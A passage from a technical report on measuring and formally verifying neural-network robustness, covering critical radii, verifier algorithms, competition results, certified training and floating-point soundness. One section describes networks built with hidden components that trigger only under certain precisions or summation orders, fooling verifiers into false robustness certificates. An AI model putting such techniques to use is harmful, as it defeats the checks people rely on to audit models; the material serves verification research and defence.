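At a radius of 0.012, which other researchers have often used, *net* looks like the safer of the two networks, but at 0.04 it is clearly the worse one. A few images are very easy to attack on *relu_4_1024*, yet it has the highest median critical radius of all 12 networks. In another comparison, one network was better at every radius, so the ranking does not always reverse.

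For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the critical radii follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If they do, the centre and spread of that bell curve determine the robust accuracy at every ε. Reversals like the one above would also be unsurprising, because the robust-accuracy curves of two log-normal distributions with different spreads cross exactly once, though possibly at a radius of no practical interest. But failing to reject a hypothesis does not prove it, and each test used only about 100 images.

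The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Bosman and colleagues take this as a sign that an analyst can learn a network's robustness from a modest sample of images.

Which images are fragile depends a good deal on the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical radius for each network and compared the rankings for each pair of networks. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 on the training images and 0.39 on the test images, where it ranged from 0.13 to 0.72. A user who cares about particular inputs therefore has to check those inputs on each candidate network, because a good overall distribution of critical radii is weak evidence that those inputs are robust.

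On a fully connected network for the harder CIFAR-10 task, the verifier completed no runs for 30% to 62% of the test images, depending on how the network was trained. For one traffic-sign network trained with PGD, 85% of the images had unresolved runs between the largest radius proven safe and the smallest radius known to fail. The average gap was 0.029, more than twice the widely used ε of 0.012. Some of these distributions are too imprecise to rank networks of similar robustness.

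### Worst-case and probabilistic scores on the same models

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of probabilistic and adversarial robustness scores. They trained 229 models on seven datasets, with ten network designs and 13 training methods. They measured each model's probabilistic robustness with random disturbances and its adversarial robustness with four attacks. Attacks can miss inputs that would fool a model, so the adversarial scores are upper limits on true robust accuracy.

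Six of the training methods were forms of adversarial training, which aims at the worst case. Others aimed directly at probabilistic robustness, mostly by replacing the worst disturbance in training with a statistic over random ones. This statistic may be the average loss (the number that training tries to reduce) or a measure weighted towards the highest losses, which lies between the average and the worst case.

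In *PRBench*, adversarial training improved both adversarial and probabilistic robustness, and in most cases it gave higher probabilistic robustness than the methods designed for it. Those methods gave better accuracy on undisturbed images, and their results carried over better from training data to new data, but their models did worse against attacks. The paper concludes that adversarial training generally provides probabilistic robustness as well, and that the reverse is not true.

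This fits the inequality between robust accuracy and the average failure share, since good worst-case behaviour limits random failures but not the reverse. The inequality alone doesn't explain the result, because it gives only a weak guarantee when robust accuracy is low. The finding also concerns whole families of training methods, so two models from the same family can still swap ranks when the measure changes, as B and C do.

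A more recent training method shows how the two aims differ inside the training process. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, assume that disturbances follow a bell curve around the original image. They prove a lower bound on probabilistic robustness and train the network to raise it. Their formula contains a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, but written out, it says that

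F ≤ (average loss under random disturbance) / (smallest loss at any failing input).

The usual loss for a classifier is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. At a failing input this probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.693. If the average loss over random disturbances is 0.05, the failure share is therefore at most 0.05/0.693, or 7.2%. Training that lowers this average also lowers the limit on the failure share. Ordinary adversarial training instead lowers the loss at the worst disturbance it can find.

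The method nevertheless trains on adversarial examples, but corrects for this by weighting each one in proportion to e^(−cL), where L is its loss and c is a constant. With c = 1, two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The most harmful example, which ordinary adversarial training would emphasize most, therefore gets the least weight. According to Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, the method consistently improves probabilistic robustness, and adding the same weights to standard PGD training can improve it too. Given what *PRBench* found for earlier methods with the same aim, some of that gain may come with a loss of robustness against attacks.

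## What can formal verification prove, and for networks of what size?

Robust accuracy and the critical radius can only be measured as precisely as the verifier allows. A verifier's success depends less on the size of the network than on how many of its ReLUs can switch on or off within the input region being checked.

### One case for each ReLU

Let z be the input to a ReLU and y its output. The ReLU is either active (z ≥ 0 and y = z) or inactive (z ≤ 0 and y = 0). Fixing one of these cases for every ReLU turns the network into a weighted sum. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can then quickly check whether the region contains a point with m ≤ 0. The network is robust if no combination of cases yields such a point.

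Network A has the margin m = 1.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). Each of its two ReLUs is either active or inactive, which gives four combinations. The results for each combination in a region of radius r are as follows.

| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Sum of the two ReLUs | Largest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 2x1 | 2r |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2r |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2r |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

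The sum never exceeds 2r, so m ≥ 1.5 − 2r. This proves that A is robust at every radius below 0.75, its critical radius.

Checking every combination is infeasible for larger networks. ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system with the ten safety properties mentioned earlier, uses networks with 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2^300 combinations per network, a 91-digit number. Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, first solves the linear constraints without the ReLU rule, so y and z may disagree. It then repairs the disagreements one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when its repairs keep failing. Even so, Ladner and colleagues note that the original checks of the ACAS Xu properties took between seconds and days, and that some never finished.

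Mixed-integer programming hands the same cases to a general-purpose optimisation program. Each ReLU gets a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If l and u are limits that z cannot cross, with l < 0 < u, four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d, y ≤ z − l(1 − d)

The constraints force y to equal z when d = 1 and to equal 0 when d = 0. The program then looks for the smallest margin in the region, and the network is robust if this minimum is above zero. Tight limits l and u make the search easier. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses this method for smaller networks, after computing tight limits by other means.

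### Why no known method is fast on every network

The SAT ReLU benchmark, by Edoardo Manino, shows where the difficulty comes from by translating 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "a or b or not c". No known method solves every 3-SAT problem quickly.

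A simplified version of the translation fits the definition of robustness used here. Every input ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets a term. For example, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1, so its term is ReLU(c − a − b), which equals 1 for that combination and 0 for the other seven combinations of 0s and 1s. Each variable x gets the term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The margin m is the sum of all the clause and variable terms. No term can be negative, so m is zero only where every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

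The perturbation region is the box of radius 0.5 around the point (0.5, …, 0.5). Since a margin of zero counts as a failure, the network is non-robust exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which makes exact verification NP-hard.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular problems can be much easier. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three of the seven tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which had up to 100 variables. A fourth tool, PyRAT, solved all 50 problems whose formulas have a solution but only 9 of the 50 whose formulas have none. Finding one solution is enough to show that a formula has one, whereas proving that none exists requires ruling out every combination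 of values.

Within a given region, many ReLUs cannot switch. If the limits on z show that it stays positive, the verifier can treat the ReLU as a plain weighted sum. Only the undecided ReLUs, whose inputs might have either sign, need two cases. Twenty of them give up to about a million combinations, and each additional one doubles that maximum. A larger ε usually leaves more ReLUs undecided. In network A, both ReLU inputs are zero at the origin, so both ReLUs are undecided at every radius.

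Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, deliberately makes verification harder by adding undecided ReLUs without changing what the network computes. For example, one can replace a value z that always lies between 1 and 3 with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which always equals z but contains two ReLUs that can each be active or inactive. The rewritten network has the same adversarial examples as the original, so a long verification time is not a sign that a network is fragile.

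### Limits in place of cases

Bound propagation avoids cases altogether. It computes limits on the values in each layer from the limits on the layer before. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, keeps only a smallest and a largest value for each number. In network A, x1 + x2 lies between −2r and 2r, so the first ReLU outputs at most 2r. The same holds for the second, and therefore

m ≥ 1.5 − 2r − 2r = 1.5 − 4r.

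Interval arithmetic proves robustness only below a radius of 0.375, half the true value. The first ReLU reaches 2r only if x2 = r, and the second only if x2 = −r. They cannot both reach 2r at once, but interval arithmetic bounds the two sums separately, as if they did not share x2.

α,β-CROWN instead limits each ReLU by straight lines, so that the limits still contain the inputs. An undecided ReLU with limits l and u never rises above the line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u:

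ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For both ReLUs of network A, l = −2r and u = 2r, so the line is z/2 + r. Adding the two lines gives

(x1 + x2)/2 + r + (x1 − x2)/2 + r = x1 + 2r ≤ 3r.

This time x2 cancels out. The margin is at least 1.5 − 3r, which proves robustness below a radius of 0.5. Many valid lines lie below an undecided ReLU, and the α in the tool's name refers to a step that adjusts their slopes to get the best limit. That step doesn't help with A, because the limit on A's margin uses only the upper lines.

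Other tools describe the possible values in a layer with a geometric shape. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, and NNV and nnenum use star sets. These shapes can also record that several values depend on the same input.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the two ideas by computing limits first and splitting into cases only where the limits are not good enough. For network A at radius 0.6, it could run as follows.

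1. The linear limits for the whole region give m ≥ 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, so the region remains open.
2. The verifier splits on the sign of x1 + x2. If this sum is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 1.2. The margin is at least 0.3, which settles this half.
3. If x1 + x2 is positive, the linear limits again give only −0.3, so the verifier also splits on the sign of x1 − x2.
4. In both of the remaining cases the two ReLUs add up to at most 1.2, and the margin is again at least 0.3.

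The proof needed three final cases instead of four. In a large network, one good limit can settle a case in which hundreds of ReLUs are still undecided, so the verifier never has to split them. The method is complete for ReLU networks because the number of cases is finite, but it may take far too long to be practical.

Current tools differ mainly in how they speed this up. α,β-CROWN computes its limits on a graphics processor and uses the sign assumed in each split when computing them, which is the step the β refers to. NeuralSAT uses a technique from 3-SAT solvers, recording the combinations of signs it has ruled out so that it doesn't try them again.

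A verifier can also split the input ranges. At radius 0.6, if it repeatedly halves the range of x2 until there are eight strips, interval arithmetic proves a margin of at least 0.15 on each strip, so network A is robust. This works well for a few inputs, but halving the range of each pixel in an MNIST image once would produce 2^784 boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

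### What the tools solve in competition

The annual competition gives the best overview of what these methods can verify. Each instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The time limits for a benchmark should add up to no more than about six hours, although a few benchmarks exceeded this in 2026. Teams run their tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most chose one with a single graphics processor.

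In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won, as it had in 2025, settling 3,164 instances (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its team built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. In both years, the organisers concluded that the best tools combine linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound.

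The table gives the share of instances that α,β-CROWN settled in seven of the benchmarks. The time limits are averages for 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled 2025 | Settled 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 2 min | 100% | 100% |
| cersyve (safety of control systems) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 1.5 min | 100% | 100% |
| Collins RUL (wear of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 min | 100% | 100% |
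| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 17 min | 100% | 95% |
| CORA (small images) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 85% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 65% | 80% |
| Networks with certified training | seven layers | 3,072 or more | 6 min | not held | 63% |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs vary, and three tools settled every instance in 2025. The CORA networks are much smaller, yet 28 of their 180 instances remained unsettled in 2026. α,β-CROWN settled the other 152, 127 with counterexamples and 25 with proofs.

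Tools have improved on ACAS Xu since Reluplex, and three now settle all 186 instances within about two minutes each. Much of this progress comes from branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without branching, found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs.

The improvement on CIFAR-100, from 65% to 80%, probably reflects better tools, but the images may also have changed, and the organisers do not yet have benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

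The overall figure of 94% may not hold for the questions a user might have, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its networks, radii and time limits. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that could already be verified with simple linear bounds, which makes the benchmark harder than a random sample. Other benchmarks are easier because only a few inputs vary.

The hardest benchmark in the table consists of networks trained with the aim of making them easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six such networks, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 images. He then picked 60 images for the competition, covering the whole range of difficulty and including 18 on which the tool had timed out. The winner settled 38 of them.

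### Large networks and narrow questions

Proofs for some small networks cover every input they can encounter. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a network that certifies the safety of a control system does so correctly in every state within fixed limits. The control systems have two to six state variables. In 2026 three tools settled all 12 instances, six with a proof and six with a counterexample.

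For large networks, a proof covers much less. The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, trained on ImageNet. Its benchmark has 18 instances. In some, one randomly chosen pixel may change, and in others all 150,528 input numbers may. α,β-CROWN must have settled at least one instance, since it scored 2,344 points overall and a zero on this benchmark would have capped its total at 2,300. But the score doesn't show whether it found a proof or a counterexample. Even a proof for one photograph in which a single pixel varies wouldn't cover other photographs or wider changes.

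Regions can also be physically narrow. The MetaRoom benchmark tests whether classifiers of indoor objects, with up to 7.4 million parameters, give the same answer when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances in 2025. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a turn of 0.00025 degrees.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they contain more kinds of nonlinear step than ReLU networks do. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them, kept them small to make them easier to verify. It also replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The networks classify about 60% of undisturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property to verify is robustness at ε = 1/255, which allows each colour value to change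 by up to one step on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. The team removed images that were easy to verify or easy to attack, which left 200. The competition's totals imply that α,β-CROWN settled at least 82 of these, and perhaps many more.

Benchmarks that involve language models do not verify the language models themselves. In safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the benchmark reduces to 30. A separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters then decides, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Only this classifier is verified, over boxes of inputs that each contain the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances in 2025. The proofs do not cover the step from the sentence to the numbers, so a rewording whose numbers fall outside the box could still lead to a wrong answer.

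### Training a network so that a verifier can check it

Verification is much easier when training has prepared the network for it. Certified training does this by including the verifier's limits in the loss. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, describe how it relates to adversarial training:

loss at an example found by an attack ≤ worst loss in the region ≤ loss computed from the limits

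Adversarial training lowers the loss on inputs found by an attack, which may miss the worst case. Certified training instead lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It bounds each class's score, usually with interval arithmetic, and computes the loss as if the correct class scored its lower bound and every other class scored its upper bound at the same time.

Networks A and B both have a critical radius of 0.75, and at radius 0.5 the smallest margin of each is 0.5. Interval arithmetic finds this margin exactly for B, which has only one ReLU, but gives a lower bound of −0.5 for A. With the usual loss for two classes, log(1 + e^(−m)), the certified loss is 0.47 for B and 0.97 for A, although the true worst-case loss is 0.47 for both. Certified training would therefore move a network away from A and towards B, even though this would not increase the critical radius.

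This pressure lowers ordinary accuracy, because the network has to give up useful combinations of ReLUs whose limits are loose. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, pure interval training gives 67.5% ordinary accuracy and 56.0% certified accuracy, the part of robust accuracy that a verifier can prove. An adversarially trained network of the same general design reaches 88.7% ordinary accuracy, but a verifier can prove almost none of its predictions robust.

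Tighter limits might seem the obvious remedy, but training with them has consistently given worse results. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that blames the shape of the loss, which becomes less continuous and harder to minimise. Recent methods keep the intervals and give them less weight:

loss = (1 − w) × adversarial loss + w × interval loss

The mixture is no longer a guaranteed upper limit on the worst loss, but this doesn't weaken the final proofs, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Melis and colleagues tested values of w from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. As w fell, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply.

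Their own method, AD-CERT, changes the adversarial part of the loss and keeps the interval part as it was. An adversarially trained "teacher" network assigns class probabilities to the original image, and the "student" network learns to give the same probabilities for an adversarial version of that image.

### Certified accuracy and attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10

Melis and colleagues tested teacher and student networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and with α,β-CROWN. All four have the same seven-layer design.

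| Network | ε | Ordinary accuracy | Survives AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2/255 | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 |
| Student | 2/255 | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| Teacher | 8/255 | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0 |
| Student | 8/255 | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

Ordinary accuracy falls by about 9 points at the smaller radius and 20 at the larger one. For the student at 8/255, the proof puts true robust accuracy at 35.8% or higher and the attack puts it at 36.7% or lower, leaving aside rounding errors and faults in the verifier.

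At 8/255, the best attacked accuracy in the table is 6.2 points higher than the best certified accuracy. About 5.3 of those points are the difference in attacked accuracy between two networks, the teacher and the student. The other 0.9 are images that the student still classifies correctly under attack but that the verifier does not prove robust. At 2/255, the gap is 7.3 points, with 4.0 from the difference between the networks and 3.3 from images without a proof.

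For each of the student's unproven images, either the region is safe but the limits were too loose to show it in time, or the region contains an adversarial example that AutoAttack missed. More computing time would settle some of these images, but nobody can tell beforehand whether they would prove safe.

It is less clear whether the teacher is really more robust than the student. AutoAttack may have missed adversarial examples for the teacher too, and almost no proofs limit how many. The entry "about 0" is based on ten images per network, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. If the verifier could prove one image in five, it would still fail on all ten about 11% of the time. The teacher's true robust accuracy at 8/255 could therefore be close to 42% or well below the student's.

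The highest certified accuracies are not in the table. At 2/255, one of Kaulen's six networks reaches 66.0%, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.5%. At 8/255, AD-CERT's 35.8% is the best result that Melis and colleagues list for a ReLU network, but SortNet, which has a different design, reaches 40.4%. SortNet is built so that no score changes by more than the L∞ distance the input moves. If the input moves by at most ε, the lead of one class over another can shrink by at most 2ε, so any image whose top class leads by more than 2ε is proved robust without any search. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies only 56.9%.

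Kaulen also trained a wider version of his best network for 2/255. α,β-CROWN certified only 60.3% of the images for the wider network but ran out of time on another 14.3%, so the wider network could still be better.

Two networks can rank in opposite orders on certified and attacked accuracy. Melis and colleagues reran an earlier training method, CC-DIST, under the same conditions as AD-CERT. At 2/255, CC-DIST has the higher attacked accuracy (70.0% against 68.4%) and AD-CERT the higher certified accuracy (65.2% against 59.8%), so neither network is provably more robust.

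## Does a proof hold for the network as it actually runs?

A verifier usually proves a theorem about a network that calculates with real numbers. A computer runs a slightly different network, because it rounds the result of almost every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the many verifiers that assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. A proof can therefore be mathematically correct but not hold for the program that people use.

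### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most network values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits: 24 in single precision (32 bits) and 53 in double precision (64 bits). Single precision can represent 16,777,216 (which is 2^24) and 16,777,218, but not the odd number between them. Under the usual rounding rule, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The result of a sum then depends on the order of its terms:

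(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In double precision both orders give 1, but the same problem appears at 2^53.

Every unit in a network adds up many products. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain that the order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed at once). A single-threaded program often adds from left to right, whereas a graphics processor may add several groups of terms in parallel and then combine the subtotals. On some systems the order varies between runs, so the same input can produce different outputs.

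Rounding can invalidate a correct proof even for the tiny network B, whose margin is 1.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2). In real arithmetic, the failure nearest the origin in L2 distance is (0.75, 0.75). The point (0.75, 0.75 − 2^−24) is slightly closer and has a positive margin of 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. But in single precision, x1 + x2 falls exactly halfway between two representable numbers and rounds up to 1.5, so the computed margin is 0, which counts as a failure. At a radius that just reaches this point, B is therefore robust in real arithmetic but not in single precision. The effect is tiny, since the two points differ in distance from the origin by only 0.00000004.

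### Networks built to change when they are deployed

Szász and colleagues distinguish the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the deployed network, which is whatever a particular combination of hardware and software computes. A verifier is theoretically sound if its limits contain the outputs of the theoretical network, and practically sound if they contain those of the deployed one. A proof calculated in exact arithmetic still describes the theoretical network, so exact arithmetic doesn't make a verifier practically sound.

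Interval arithmetic can miss a deployed network's output, even when it rounds its limits carefully, if the network adds numbers in a different order. Take the sum 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 in single precision. From left to right, no step needs rounding, so interval arithmetic returns exactly 2. A program that starts with 16,777,216 loses each 1 to rounding and returns 0. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist in every environment that allows all orders of addition. If the verifier knows the deployed order and follows it, the interval contains the deployed result. Otherwise, the verifier would have to find the orders that give the smallest and largest results, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard.

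To test real verifiers, they took an MNIST network trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.1 and made five adversarial versions of it. Each version has a small extra component whose output depends on how the computer carries out a sum. In some environments the component has no effect, and in others it makes the network give wrong answers. In two versions the component responds to precision, 32-bit in one and 64-bit in the other. In the remaining three, Order1, Order2 and Order3, it responds to the order of the terms. All five versions are 98.11% accurate when the component has no effect, and their accuracy drops to 0.11% when it is triggered.

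The team ran the three order-sensitive networks in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (ordinary or graphics) and batch size (one or ten images). The batch size alone could change the outcome. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, Order1 worked normally on batches of ten images but failed when it received the images one at a time.

They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 MNIST test images. A configuration passed if it certified none of the images as robust.

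| Network | Where it misbehaved | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | at the precision it targets | 0 of 10 |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

The verifiers had no information about where the networks would run. In the precision test, each configuration calculated at one precision and received the network that misbehaves at the other. This shows that a proof made for one precision may not carry over to another, a narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. Order3 is harder to judge because no environment in the experiment triggered it. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should reject it anyway, since it is very hard to list all the orders a complex system might use. They attribute the four passes on Order2 to luck, such as intervals that happened to be wide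 enough.

Zombori and colleagues misled verifiers in a different way in 2021. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack exploited rounding inside the verifier's optimisation program, whereas the newer networks exploit rounding that happens when the network is deployed. The newer work reuses the earlier method of building a hidden component into a network. When Szász and colleagues tried the 2021 network on their verifiers, eight configurations produced a result, and three of them (MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly) wrongly certified it.

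### What rounding does to ordinary networks

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes an attack that alters only the images. It moves each test image until it lies almost exactly at distance ε from a failure, where a rounding error can change the result. MIPVerify, a complete verifier, reported that the network was robust on all 32 original images and their altered copies. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved robustness for 29 of the originals and none of the copies. Its loose limits gave some protection against borderline cases, but according to the paper, an attacker who can choose the network's structure and weights can defeat incomplete verifiers as well.

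Murray tested how far this protection goes, using a certifier that relies on a Lipschitz constant L. This number limits how much the margin can change per unit of L2 distance, so an input is robust at radius ε if

m(x) > L·ε.

The certifier, by Tobler and colleagues, calculates with exact fractions and overestimates L, which leaves some margin for error. A formal proof also covers the program itself. Murray nevertheless found false certificates for three ordinarily trained networks, one each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (clothing images). These occurred only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, but the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009 when the same networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic.

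At the usual radii for these networks, such as 0.3 for MNIST, Murray searched around every certified test image for an ordinary 8-bit image that the network classified differently, and found none. He then changed the weights in a way that barely affects the theoretical network but makes rounding errors about a million times larger. The altered MNIST network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 images. This time the search found counterexamples to 24 of the certificates for MNIST, 204 (2.5%) for the altered Fashion MNIST network and 370 (7.9%) for the altered CIFAR-10 network. Because the search can miss counterexamples, the true numbers may be higher, including for the unaltered networks.

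Small discrepancies also arise without an attacker. At the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results again, accepting counterexamples that missed the required threshold by up to 0.000001. Under the second scoring, 51 proofs by NNV, CORA, NeuralSAT and PyRAT changed from correct to incorrect.

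Some of those proofs may still have been right. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem, so a proof of the original property and a counterexample to the relaxed one can both be valid. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample whose output misses the threshold by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts against another tool's proof.

### Mistakes in the verifiers

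A verifier can also produce a false proof because of a bug unrelated to rounding. Such a bug is easy to miss if no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every instance of a vision transformer benchmark as proved. No tool had found a counterexample, and the organisers only later traced Marabou's results to problems with an external solver.

Zhou and colleagues planted 206 wrong answers in SoundnessBench so that the correct verdict would be known in advance. They kept the margin of each wrong answer narrow because attacks find clearer errors more easily. They also included regions without planted wrong answers, so developers cannot assume that every region is non-robust.

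α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of values with its mean. The two tools share a software library that computes their limits. The library assumed that the distance between neighbouring blocks always equals the width of a block, and gave wrong limits when it didn't. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, because both made it. The developers have since fixed the library.

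The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of the 30 planted points in three networks, and the cause is unknown. None of the tested tools gave a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks or for the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling.

The competition's own error counts do not show how many proofs were false, because they include cases in which a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. A new tool, Agate, had 955, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

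### Remedies, their coverage and their cost

One established remedy, which PyRAT uses, is interval arithmetic with outward rounding. The verifier always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. This prevents errors in the verifier's own calculations, but it covers the deployed network only if the verifier also accounts for that network's precision and order of operations.

Murray instead adds an allowance D for the largest difference that rounding can make to the margin anywhere in the region. In outline, the check becomes

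m(x) > L·ε + D.

The number of certificates lost to rounding depends on the network and the precision. In single precision on MNIST, the share of test images both classified correctly and certified fell only from 95.4% to 95.3%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0% to 27.5%, even after measurements in double precision had tightened D. The share for ERAN, an older tool that also accounts for rounding, fell from 41.3% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10, although Murray's comparison left out part of ERAN's rounding allowance. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates.

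Murray's certifier takes a few milliseconds per image and certifies nothing for the networks with altered weights. However, it handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and its guarantee holds only if the computer rounds each operation separately in the standard way. Some accelerators merge several operations into one, so the guarantee does not cover them.

Another option is to translate the network into ordinary program code and use a general software verifier that models each floating-point operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight such verifiers on 912 problems. In its basic setting, ESBMC made no errors but settled only 162 problems. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo gave ten false proofs. These methods describe the running program more closely, but they currently leave most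 problems unsolved.

Fixed-point networks avoid much of the difficulty. Like the quantized Parkinson's networks, they store every value as a whole number of equal steps, so addition is exact in any order unless a result grows too large for the available digits. Multiplication may still need rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues therefore regard fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practically sound verification. The approach does not help if the deployed network runs in floating point.

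Proof certificates address mistakes in the verifier. The verifier records the steps of its proof, and a second, simpler program checks each one. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods are tied to particular verifiers and can't check most others. The competition does not yet require certificates, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. A certificate covers only the theorem it proves. If that theorem is about real numbers, the second program can confirm every step without checking how the deployed network rounds. Murray's false certificates came from a certifier that had already been proved correct.

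### How far symbolic methods are sound

Downing and Bultan claim that symbolic methods are sound, and mathematically they are. For the claim to hold for a deployed network, the verifier's code must also be correct and the proof must account for the machine's arithmetic. Few current tools account for that arithmetic, and none that Szász and colleagues tested covers every possible order of operations.

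How much this matters depends on where the network comes from. Coding errors, differences between machines and rounding failures very close to a decision boundary all occur by accident. In the experiments described here, rounding produced false certificates on ordinary test images at the usual radii, or completely changed a network's behaviour, only when the network had been deliberately altered. Someone who verifies a network they trained themselves, in single or double precision, therefore has more reason to worry about bugs in the verifier than about rounding. If the network comes from an untrusted supplier, a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic does not rule out hidden behaviour in deployment.

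## How can the share of failing inputs be counted or bounded without sampling?

The case analysis that proves a network robust can also measure how much of an input region fails. A binary verifier only checks whether any case contains a failure. To find the failure share, a program has to measure the failing part of every case and add up the results.

### Counting by cases on network A

At radius 1, the perturbation region of network A is a square of area 4. The lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 cut it into four triangles, each of area 1. Neither ReLU switches on or off inside a triangle, so the margin there is a single weighted sum, and a straight line separates failures from correct answers.

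| Active ReLUs | Margin | Fails where | Failing area |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1.5 − 2x1 | x1 ≥ 0.75 | 0.4375 |
| only the first | 1.5 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5 | 0.0625 |
| only the second | 1.5 − x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 ≥ 1.5 | 0.0625 |
| neither | 1.5 | nowhere | 0 |

When both ReLUs are active, the failing part is a strip 0.25 wide whose parallel sides measure 1.5 and 2. When only the first is active, the failing part is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 1). The four areas add up to 0.5625, which again gives a failure share of 9/64, or 14.1%.

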